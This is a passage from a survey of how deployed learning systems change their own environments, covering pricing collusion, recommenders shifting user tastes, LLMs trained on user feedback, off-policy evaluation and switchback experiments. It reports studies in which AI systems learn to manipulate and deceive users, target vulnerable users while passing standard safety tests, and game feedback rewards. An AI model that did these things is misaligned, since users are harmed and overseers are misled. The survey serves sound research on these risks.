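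*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. Each program could base its price on the previous round's prices but couldn't communicate with its rival. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, the programs' profits typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

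Each program treated its rival as part of the environment, and neither tried to shape the other. They still learned to punish price cuts. Foerster and colleagues' independent learners could also see the previous round, but they learned to defect. Independent learning can therefore lead to either competition or collusion, depending on the algorithm and the game.

Later researchers questioned how much these simulations reveal about real markets. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued that high prices can result from too little exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting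 is profitable.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted pricing software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the evidence for learned collusion is indirect, because the researchers couldn't observe the software and inferred when a station had adopted it from sudden changes in its pricing.

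Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models set prices in a simulated market while keeping written notes on their plans and past results. Their weights stayed fixed, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. This seems to be partly because they set prices to avoid a price war. Small differences in the wording of their instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, substantially affected how high the prices went.

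## Users who change in response to the system

If a music service plays jazz too often, a listener may tire of it, which lowers the service's reward. Users' tastes can also shift towards what a service shows them, which can increase its reward. A service rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what its users like or by making them like whatever is easiest to supply.

### A two-day example

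Suppose a news service shows a user either a varied page or a page of outrage each day. Let the hidden variable z be the user's taste, which is either calm or agitated. The expected clicks per day are:

| | Varied page | Outrage page |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 6 | 4 |
| Agitated user | 3 | 9 |

An outrage page makes a calm user agitated by the next day, while a varied page leaves the user's state z unchanged. The change is agent-induced because the next state z′ depends on the agent's action.

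The user starts calm. An agent that looks one day ahead shows the varied page because it earns 6 clicks, while outrage earns 4. The user stays calm, so the agent shows the varied page again on the second day and earns 12 clicks in total. An agent that plans for both days shows outrage twice and earns 4 + 9 = 13. If it discounts the second day by γ, it still prefers outrage when γ is above 2/3.

By the user's first-day tastes, two outrage pages are worth only 8 clicks, 4 fewer than two varied pages. The robot that ran every day did badly because its learning method did not account for its effect on z. Here, the agent that accounts for its effect on z gets the higher reward, and the fault is in the reward, which counts clicks based on the user's changed tastes.

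The one-day agent is safe only if it never tries the outrage page. If it shows outrage once as an experiment, the user becomes agitated, outrage earns 9 clicks compared with 3, and the agent shows it every day from then on. The user has changed permanently, even though the agent had no incentive to change them.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. If a crash predictor is trained in summer and then used on snowy roads, the shift is exogenous. If drivers heed its warnings and crash less, the shift is auto-induced and, in this case, welcome.

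Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner will use such a shift to improve its score. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if enough training would lead the learner to act on it. They used two "unit tests" to check whether a designer can hide the incentive by training the learner to maximize only its immediate reward. These tests are problems so small that a learner is sure to act on any incentive revealed to it.

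In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, although always cooperating would give it more reward in the long run. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is giving up immediate reward to increase later reward.

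Ordinary learners passed the test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a kind of *meta-learning*, in which an outer program adjusts how the learners learn. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from its immediate reward, which had not changed, but the outer program kept those that were doing well, and these tended to be the ones that had cooperated a step earlier.

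The other test gave the same result for prediction. A learner has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. With population-based training, learners often guessed above 0.5, even though this made their current prediction worse.

The incentive can affect behavior even without an outer program. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimated value for cooperating could therefore be about as high as for defecting.

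The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner comes next, so cooperating gives it no advantage when the outer program selects among learners. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners and selection after every step.

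Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. The simulated users grow more interested in the topics they see, and they return more often if they like those topics. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift in users' interests, so these results are evidence about how training methods use such drift but don't indicate how much real readers change.

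### Short horizons

The most obvious way to remove the incentive is to have the system plan over a shorter horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) support this with a theorem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose the user has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the shift than it ever could before, then every optimal policy causes the shift once the horizon is long enough. In the news example, the average is 9 after the shift and 6 before it.

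But an agent with a short horizon also ignores the later harm its influence causes. Suppose clickbait gets 8 clicks today and a good article gets 6, but a reader who feels cheated by clickbait clicks only twice on each later day. The one-day agent chooses the clickbait, which an agent with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Short horizons also rule out useful influence that takes several steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea. And the unit tests show that a learner designed to look only one step ahead may not behave that way.

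### Comparison with a baseline

Another approach lets the system plan ahead but penalizes it for shifting users' preferences away from what they would otherwise have become. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and an item's features as a list x. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the user's engagement with the item, uᵀx. The recommender's only data are the items it offered and the one the user picked. The researchers trained a model on records of these choices to infer each user's preferences and predict how those preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed.

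They then scored each chosen item three times: by the user's current tastes, by the user's initial tastes, and by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The penalized recommenders maximized the sum of all three scores. These are the results for simulated users when the researchers knew exactly how tastes changed:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
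|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but scored worst by the other two standards. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%. The one-step recommender also changed users, though less.

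In practice nobody knows exactly how tastes change, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders using only the learned model. The penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized one's estimated score by natural tastes was 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. An engineer relying on the model would have chosen the better recommender but badly underestimated how far the worse one shifted users' tastes.

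This remedy's baseline is hard to justify. A random feed influences people too, and in this simulation it moved users in roughly the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Using users' initial tastes as the baseline instead penalizes any system that helps someone develop a new interest. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed, and they acknowledge that their penalty will also count against some safe recommenders. The simulated users were also more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so the recommender could earn more reward by moving them to the predictable regions. Manipulating real users may not be rewarded in the same way.

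### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to change users without penalizing the change itself. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A user's political views are an example. An agent has an incentive to control a delicate variable Z only if a causal path runs from its action through Z to its reward. Their objective removes that path from the calculation by scoring each action as if Z had developed as it would have under some default action.

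If the default in the news example is the varied page, which does not change z, the agent evaluates outrage on day one as if the user will still be calm on day two. It expects at most 4 + 6 = 10 clicks if it starts with outrage, compared with 12 for two varied pages, so it shows the varied page.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short way, which runs beside a river. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way earns 10, but only if the person is in the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with the path-specific objective assumes that the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it goes the long way. But if it accidentally bumps the person into the river, it takes the short way, which is now clear. Likewise, if a news reader becomes agitated for any reason, an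 agent with this objective will show that reader outrage from then on.

The method therefore requires what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at Z is unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, which isn't stable in this sense. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted because users always grew fonder of what they saw, and accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The results also suggest why context swapping had failed. It limited drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, which increased drift.

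Beyond a single step, the method also maximizes a quantity that no experiment can measure, because that quantity combines the effects of an action with the tastes of a user who never experienced that action. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions, and so depends on a user model like the one that produced the wrong natural-taste score.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers have traditionally paid people to rate responses, but users' own reactions are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training small models on simulated user feedback can teach them to manipulate and deceive users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users, learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle. Within a few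 rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2% of therapy users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their described traits and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

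Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and start talking users out of making them.

This experiment mostly shows a model exploiting users as they already are. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the simulated therapy users wanted encouragement from the start. Users came closest to changing in a task where they asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the chatbot talked them into it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, which should in theory lead to more manipulation, but training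 was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

The problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

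Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a reward more precisely in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a controlled experiment at Meta. They trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, which about one in a thousand did. They then trained two versions of Meta's chatbot with these predictions as part of the reward, and randomly assigned users to one of the two or to a version trained without the predictions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

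| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the increases are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have sent many.

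Users often send a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbots therefore learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn. In effect, they moved the conversation into a state where hearts are common. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but users could have sent them without their tastes changing.

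Other researchers are training models on users' replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability a model gives each word of its answer before and after it reads the user's reply. If the user complains, words that become less likely get a negative signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' replies helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

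*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on a fixed set of conversations but argues that a deployed model would gain much more from continual updates. Continual updating would also make lasting influence on users more rewarding, because training once on old conversations can't reward a model for its later effects on users. If a company keeps collecting feedback from the same people and keeps the versions that score best, it has the same role as the outer program in the unit tests.

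### Do real users change?

Studies of real recommenders have found different effects. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) cites some online experiments in which recommendations led individuals to explore more, while overall demand became concentrated on fewer items, and others in which recommendations narrowed individuals' choices. According to the paper, such experiments tend to be short and subject to the platform's policies, so they could easily miss slow changes in taste.

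A lasting change in users' behaviour can come from a change in the recommender, even if the users themselves haven't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and had rearranged their feeds. To distinguish this effect from persuasion, a researcher could later show the same feed to users who had been exposed to the campaign and users who hadn't. If the two groups still behaved differently, the users themselves would have changed.

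The most direct evidence that chatbots change their users comes from experiments that follow people over time. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that in these experiments, sustained exposure to flattering AI made people less satisfied with real-world social interactions and less inclined to ask close friends and family for advice. If so, these changes make users more likely to return to the chatbot.

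Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead to actions that conflict with the user's values. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got more thumbs-up than average. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward it for conversations that carry these risks.

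Such risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. But the users who leave ratings may have changed over that time, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model. They found no case in which a user had clearly taken on the chatbot's values. Their method would rarely detect one, since they examined single conversations and relied on users recognizing the harm before the conversation ended.

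Users can also respond by leaving. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and stopped using it for anything except practical tasks. If wary users leave, average ratings for flattery will rise even though nobody has come to like it more. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a change in who uses the system from a change in what a given user wants, though both can raise the same score.

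Changes in taste may also wear off. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting, cut back on recommended content, and then return to their earlier views. This behavior is an assumption taken from psychology and was not measured in a platform's users. If it holds, the influence is agent-induced but reversible, and a company could study it by experiment without doing permanent damage.

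### Which preferences should count?

Researchers can test whether a system changes its users, but they can't determine from data alone whether the change is bad. Adding the user's tastes to the state gives an ordinary stationary MDP, just as adding ice or motor wear does, but the designer still has to decide which tastes to use when scoring each step.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalize this with a *dynamic reward MDP*, which has a separate reward function for each state of mind the user could be in. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but after seeing them once he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at +100. If the reward is Bob's rating at each moment, the total is 0 after two showings and +100 after three. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would want the system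 never to show them, and the changed Bob, who would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call this *normative ambiguity*.

We can't tell from the numbers who is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the mathematics is the same, but many people would approve.

Their second example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will push him into a career that he then rates at −10 per step. With Bob, Derek and the clickbait problem, Carroll and colleagues find a fault in each of eight possible objectives:

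| Objective | Whose tastes score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is over two steps |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Turns Bob into one even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Locks in existing tastes, good or bad; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Can still make Derek a poet; gives up on improving tastes beyond their natural course |
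| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, but the system must leave their course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for one step | Chooses clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer judges correct | Requires a moral judgment; can still move users away from those tastes |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | Allows only inaction in Bob's case |

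Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long horizon optimize something close to real-time reward. Training on people's ratings of finished responses is closer to final reward, since it counts only what people think after the response has affected them.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of tastes without becoming worse by another. This permits influence that the user would welcome with any of those tastes, such as teaching they would value both as a beginner and as an expert. But a policy is ruled out if it is worse than doing nothing by even one possible set of tastes, and "doing nothing" is hard to define for a search engine or a news feed.

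*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this work that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, and argues for governing it instead of trying to stay neutral. That seems right about influence in general, but it leaves open which kinds to prevent. Sharma and colleagues offer one test: whether the person's beliefs are accurate, and whether their judgments and actions fit their own values. By this standard, a change in behaviour or even the loss of a skill isn't harmful in itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no worse off.

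Asking users afterwards whether they regret a change is an unreliable way to tell whether it harmed them. In about 50 cases in Sharma and colleagues' data, people had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot, and they often regretted it at once. In about 50 others, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group still believed the theories and expressed no regret. A measure based on regret would miss most of these cases, because the influence had also changed the judgment people would use to assess it.

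## Predicting what a system will change before it is deployed

Once a system has changed people's judgment, they are poorly placed to assess the change. It would be better to predict the system's effects before releasing it, but at that stage a company usually has only data logged under an older policy.

### Two explanations for one log

Suppose a delivery robot has climbed a hill 30 times a month, and its probability of arriving on time on that route has fallen by 0.06 a month. Assume the monthly fall equals a + bn, where n is the number of climbs that month, a is the fall due to outside causes such as corrosion, and b is the fall due to wear from one climb. The log lets us infer only that a + 30b = 0.06. Outside causes alone could explain the fall (a = 0.06, b = 0), and so could wear alone (a = 0, b = 0.002).

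Now the company considers a policy that sends a new robot over the hill only five times a month. If outside causes are responsible, the on-time probability falls from 0.95 to 0.59 in six months. If wear is responsible, it falls only to 0.89. Each on-time parcel earns 10, so a trip over the hill would then earn an average of either 5.9 or 8.9, compared with 8 on the main road. Ten more years of data from the old policy wouldn't show which cause is responsible.

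Varying the policy separates the robot's effect from outside causes. Suppose the robot climbs only 10 times a month for some months, and the probability falls by 0.03 in each of them. Then a + 10b = 0.03, which gives b = 0.0015 and a = 0.015, so outside causes account for a quarter of the original decline. With five climbs a month, the hill would still be worth about 8.15 after six months, slightly more than the main road.

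The company should pick the quiet months at random, because if they all fell in summer, dry weather could explain the slower decline. It also needs many months or many robots. An on-time rate based on 30 deliveries has a standard error of more than 0.05, which is too large to reliably detect a fall of 0.03.

The same problem arises with predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider a lender whose risk score affects the interest rate that a borrower pays. If the score is a fixed function of the borrower's record, the data can't show whether risky borrowers default because of their circumstances or because of the higher rate. They prove that a lender that has recorded its scores can separate the two effects in any of three situations:

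- The score is partly random, so similar borrowers pay different rates.
- The score takes only a few values. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff must come from the score.
- The score depends on the record in a more complicated way than defaults themselves do. Any matching complications in the default data must then come from the score.

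These results assume that a score affects only the borrower it describes and doesn't change the borrower's record. They cover a single known channel of influence. The wider task is to use interaction data to work out which part of an environment has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

### How OPEN corrects for the logging policy

The OPEN estimator of Chandak and colleagues uses data logged under one policy, β, to predict the future performance of another, π. They assume that conditions always change by the same rule, and call this assumption *higher-order stationarity*. The rule links J_{i+1}(π), the expected return of π in episode i+1, to J_i(π) and the policy the agent ran in episode i. In practice, the method can use several past values of J instead of one.

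Suppose again that the robot earns 8 by walking or 10 by running, and that each run lowers all later rewards by 1%. In the log, the robot walked on three days in four, chosen at random. The company wants to know what would happen if the robot ran on three days in four instead.

OPEN first estimates how well π would have done on each past day. It uses *importance sampling*, which multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the action's probability under π to its probability under β. This ratio, or weight, is 0.75/0.25 = 3 for a running day and 1/3 for a walking day. While the motors are new, the estimates are 30 after a run and about 2.7 after a walk. They average 9.5, which is the correct expected reward for π, but their standard deviation is about 12. In longer episodes, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps, so ten steps with a ratio of 3 give a weight of 59,049.

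These estimates still contain the wear that β caused. Rewards in the log fell by an average of 0.25% a day, but under π they would fall by 0.75% a day. OPEN therefore uses the weight from each day a second time, on the estimate for the following day:

E_π[J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π)] = E_β[ρ_i Ĵ_{i+1}(π) | M_i],

where ρ_i is the weight for episode i, M_i is the environment in that episode, and Ĵ is the importance-sampling estimate. The decline after a running day now counts three times as much, and 0.25 × 3 × 1% gives the correct 0.75%. After 200 days, π would earn about 22% of what it earned at first. An engineer who simply extended the trend in the log would predict 61%.

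The remaining step is to estimate the rule that links one day's performance to the next. In this example, J_{i+1}(π) = θJ_i(π), with θ = 0.9925. An ordinary regression gets θ badly wrong because its input, Ĵ_i, is so noisy. The noise multiplies the estimate by J²/(J² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and collecting more data doesn't remove this error. Here the factor is about 90/(90 + 140), so the regression gives θ ≈ 0.39 and forecasts that performance will fall by 61% every day.

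OPEN removes it with an *instrumental variable*, a quantity related to the true input but not to the noise in it. The previous day's estimate, Ĵ_{i−1}, meets both conditions. The method predicts Ĵ_i from Ĵ_{i−1} and runs the regression on the prediction instead of on Ĵ_i itself. For a linear rule, this gives

θ̂ = Σ ρ_i Ĵ_{i−1} Ĵ_{i+1} / Σ Ĵ_{i−1} Ĵ_i.

This formula never multiplies an estimate by itself, so the noise averages out and θ̂ approaches the true θ as the log grows. OPEN then applies the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast future episodes. The version that Chandak and colleagues tested weights the squared errors instead of the rewards, which reduces the variance.

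This works only if β sometimes takes the actions that π would take. If the logged robot had never run, no weighting could recover the effect of running. This is the same requirement as varying the number of climbs. But a company that plans to keep its current policy doesn't need to identify what is causing the change, because every weight is then 1 and the past trend already includes the policy's effects.

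The proof also requires the next environment to depend on the logged actions and not on the policy that chose them. Motor wear meets this condition, but shops that split their orders to suit an announced rule don't, because the log contains no reactions to an unannounced rule. Effects that skip an episode, such as heat today that speeds up wear tomorrow, would need further corrections.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

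Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on these tasks:

| Task | What changes | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that walks or runs | Running lowers later rewards | Agent-induced |
| Mountain car, which has to build up speed to climb a hill | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed | Agent-induced |
| Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes | The patient's body parameters swing between two settings | Exogenous |
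| Dispatching four air ambulances across 34 zones | The rate of urgent calls swings, and ambulances get slower with use | Mixed |

For each task, the experiments used 2,000 logged episodes to predict the average return over the next 200, with 30 trials for each method at each speed of change. The comparison methods were an estimator that ignores change, the same estimator using only the latest 400 episodes, and Pro-WLS, which fits a curve to past performance and treats all change as exogenous.

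The estimator that ignores change did well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change got faster. Pro-WLS followed the trends better, but it did much worse than OPEN when the agent caused some or all of the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that using only recent data gives strongly biased predictions of the distant future, because conditions then may differ from recent ones too.

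OPEN also beat Pro-WLS on the diabetes task, where the second correction is unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the curves in Pro-WLS, which are sensitive to their settings and extrapolate poorly. Some of OPEN's advantage on the other tasks may therefore come from better extrapolation rather than its treatment of the driver. Running OPEN on those tasks without the second correction would show how much.

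When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that their mean squared error was high. The method also gives a single number with no confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues warn that using it in its current form in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. For now, it is better suited to flagging policies that may do damage than to certifying that a policy is safe.

### What experiments can detect

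In a standard randomized trial, a company gives the new policy to a random half of its users. Outside trends affect both halves alike, so the difference between them measures the effect of the policy, provided that neither half affects the other.

That condition often fails. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tries a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers. Those drivers change how they work, which affects the drivers who still have the old prices. Companies therefore use *switchback experiments*, in which the whole city gets the same randomly chosen version during each block of time.

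*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing block length. Frequent switching keeps the two versions balanced over time, while longer blocks let the effects of the previous version fade. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, illustrate the drawback of long blocks with 20,000 ride requests divided into 20 blocks, each with a fare of either $2 or $2.20 per mile. The experiment has only 20 random assignments, regardless of the number of requests. If a fare affects the next 200 requests, the analyst can drop the first 200 from each block and still compare all 20 blocks.

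The longer a fare's effect lasts, the less of the data the analyst can use. If a fare affects the next 1,500 requests, the analyst has to join the blocks into ten pairs and keep only those in which both blocks had the same fare. On average, five pairs remain. Liu and Zhong's test compares the actual result with the results under all possible reassignments of fares to these pairs. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 reassignments, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.03, however large the effect is. If a fare affects the next 3,500 requests, the analyst needs groups of four blocks with the same fare, and there is about an even chance that the experiment contains none.

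Assuming that a treatment's effects fade sooner than they do biases the estimate of the total effect. In a simulation by Bojinov and colleagues, the total effect was 3, and each treatment continued to affect outcomes for two further periods. Allowing for only one further period gave an estimate of 2, while allowing for three gave the correct estimate with about 50% more variance. Assuming too long a duration is therefore safer than assuming too short a one.

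The duration can be estimated from data, but this takes a long time. In single simulated runs with a stronger effect, Bojinov and colleagues' test rejected the one-period assumption with 2,010 periods but not with 1,020. If each period is an hour, 2,010 periods take about 12 weeks, while a typical ride-hailing experiment lasts a few weeks. Liu and Zhong's tests give only a lower bound on the duration, so a failure to find longer effects doesn't show that there are none. In the simulations of *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025), the duration was much easier to detect with experiments at several centres than at one.

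A trial can also be too small to cause the reaction that full deployment would. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) discusses a tuition subsidy. A trial that gives the subsidy to a few students measures how many more people enrol at today's graduate wages. Giving it to everyone would increase the supply of graduates, which would shrink their wage advantage and make college less attractive. In one setting that the paper cites, ignoring this reaction would make the estimate wrong by an order of magnitude. *Operational Dosage* (2024) shows that a similar error arises when a service gains users but not staff. If ten nurses look after 100 patients in the trial and 1,000 after the launch, each patient gets far less of their time, and the trial may overstate the benefit.

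Other reactions take time. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the effect measured during an experiment doesn't always predict the effect after a full launch, once users have changed their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies at Google of *ads blindness*, people's tendency to stop noticing ads. A short trial of extra ads measures the additional clicks but ends before users learn to ignore the ads. These studies contributed to Google's decision to halve the number of ads on mobile searches.

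Even a long trial can't reveal a reaction that depends on people recognizing the new policy, such as drivers cutting in front of cars they know drive carefully.

### The train-test-deploy gap

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that deploying capable AI normally causes its environment to react, and that mainstream AI development treats these reactions as exceptions. People, institutions and rival algorithms respond as a system gets better at dealing with them, whereas a benchmark with fixed questions stays the same.

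*Endogenous nonstationarity* here means a change in transitions or rewards that happens because other agents adapt to the deployed policy. Agent-induced change is broader, since it also includes effects such as motor wear, which don't involve other agents adapting. The *train-test-deploy gap* is J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), where J_train is the policy's expected return in the environment that produced the historical data, and J_deploy is its expected return after other agents have responded.

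They also claim that a system which exploits historical patterns more aggressively makes others adapt faster. Suppose a courier's data show that each trip down a quiet street saves 2 minutes. Residents start parking in the way, and the more vans they see, the more they do it, so with θ trips a day each trip really saves 2 − 0.05θ minutes:

| Trips per day | Predicted saving (minutes) | Actual saving (minutes) | Gap |
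|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Above 20 trips, each additional trip raises the predicted saving but lowers the actual saving. Trivedi and colleagues call this property *self-undermining*. Formally, ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0, so a small step in the direction that improves training performance fastest makes deployment performance worse.

The proposition gives sufficient conditions for this: the other agents respond optimally to the policy, their responses vary smoothly with it and harm the company that deployed it, and the harm outweighs the direct gain. The conclusion follows from the chain rule. But the conditions assume most of what is in dispute, namely that the responses are strong and harmful. The proposition also has no time variable, so it can't show that more aggressive systems make others adapt faster.

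A gap can exist without this property. Suppose the residents instead get the council to install speed bumps, which delay every van by half a minute, regardless of how many vans there are. The actual saving is 1.5θ, a quarter less than the company forecast, but more trips still save more time.

The paper's wider claims are forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to cause sharper reactions, and they think a superintelligence built without regard to such reactions would probably not be cooperative. They also reject the reply that a sufficiently capable system could predict how others will respond. Past data don't cover a situation the system itself creates, people may react to the prediction, and there are too many actors to model in full. These obstacles are real, but their severity depends on the case. Prediction can work when responses follow a steady rule, as OPEN shows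 for wear. But Trivedi and colleagues, who list reweighting logs as a possible way to evaluate systems, note that nobody has yet extended it to strategic opponents.

In *dynamic evaluation*, a proposed method, the other parties in a test adapt to the system being tested. The designer has to decide how those parties learn, how far each side models the other, and what kind of equilibrium the score should measure. The accuracy of the results is limited by how realistically the simulated people behave.

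### How surroundings have adapted

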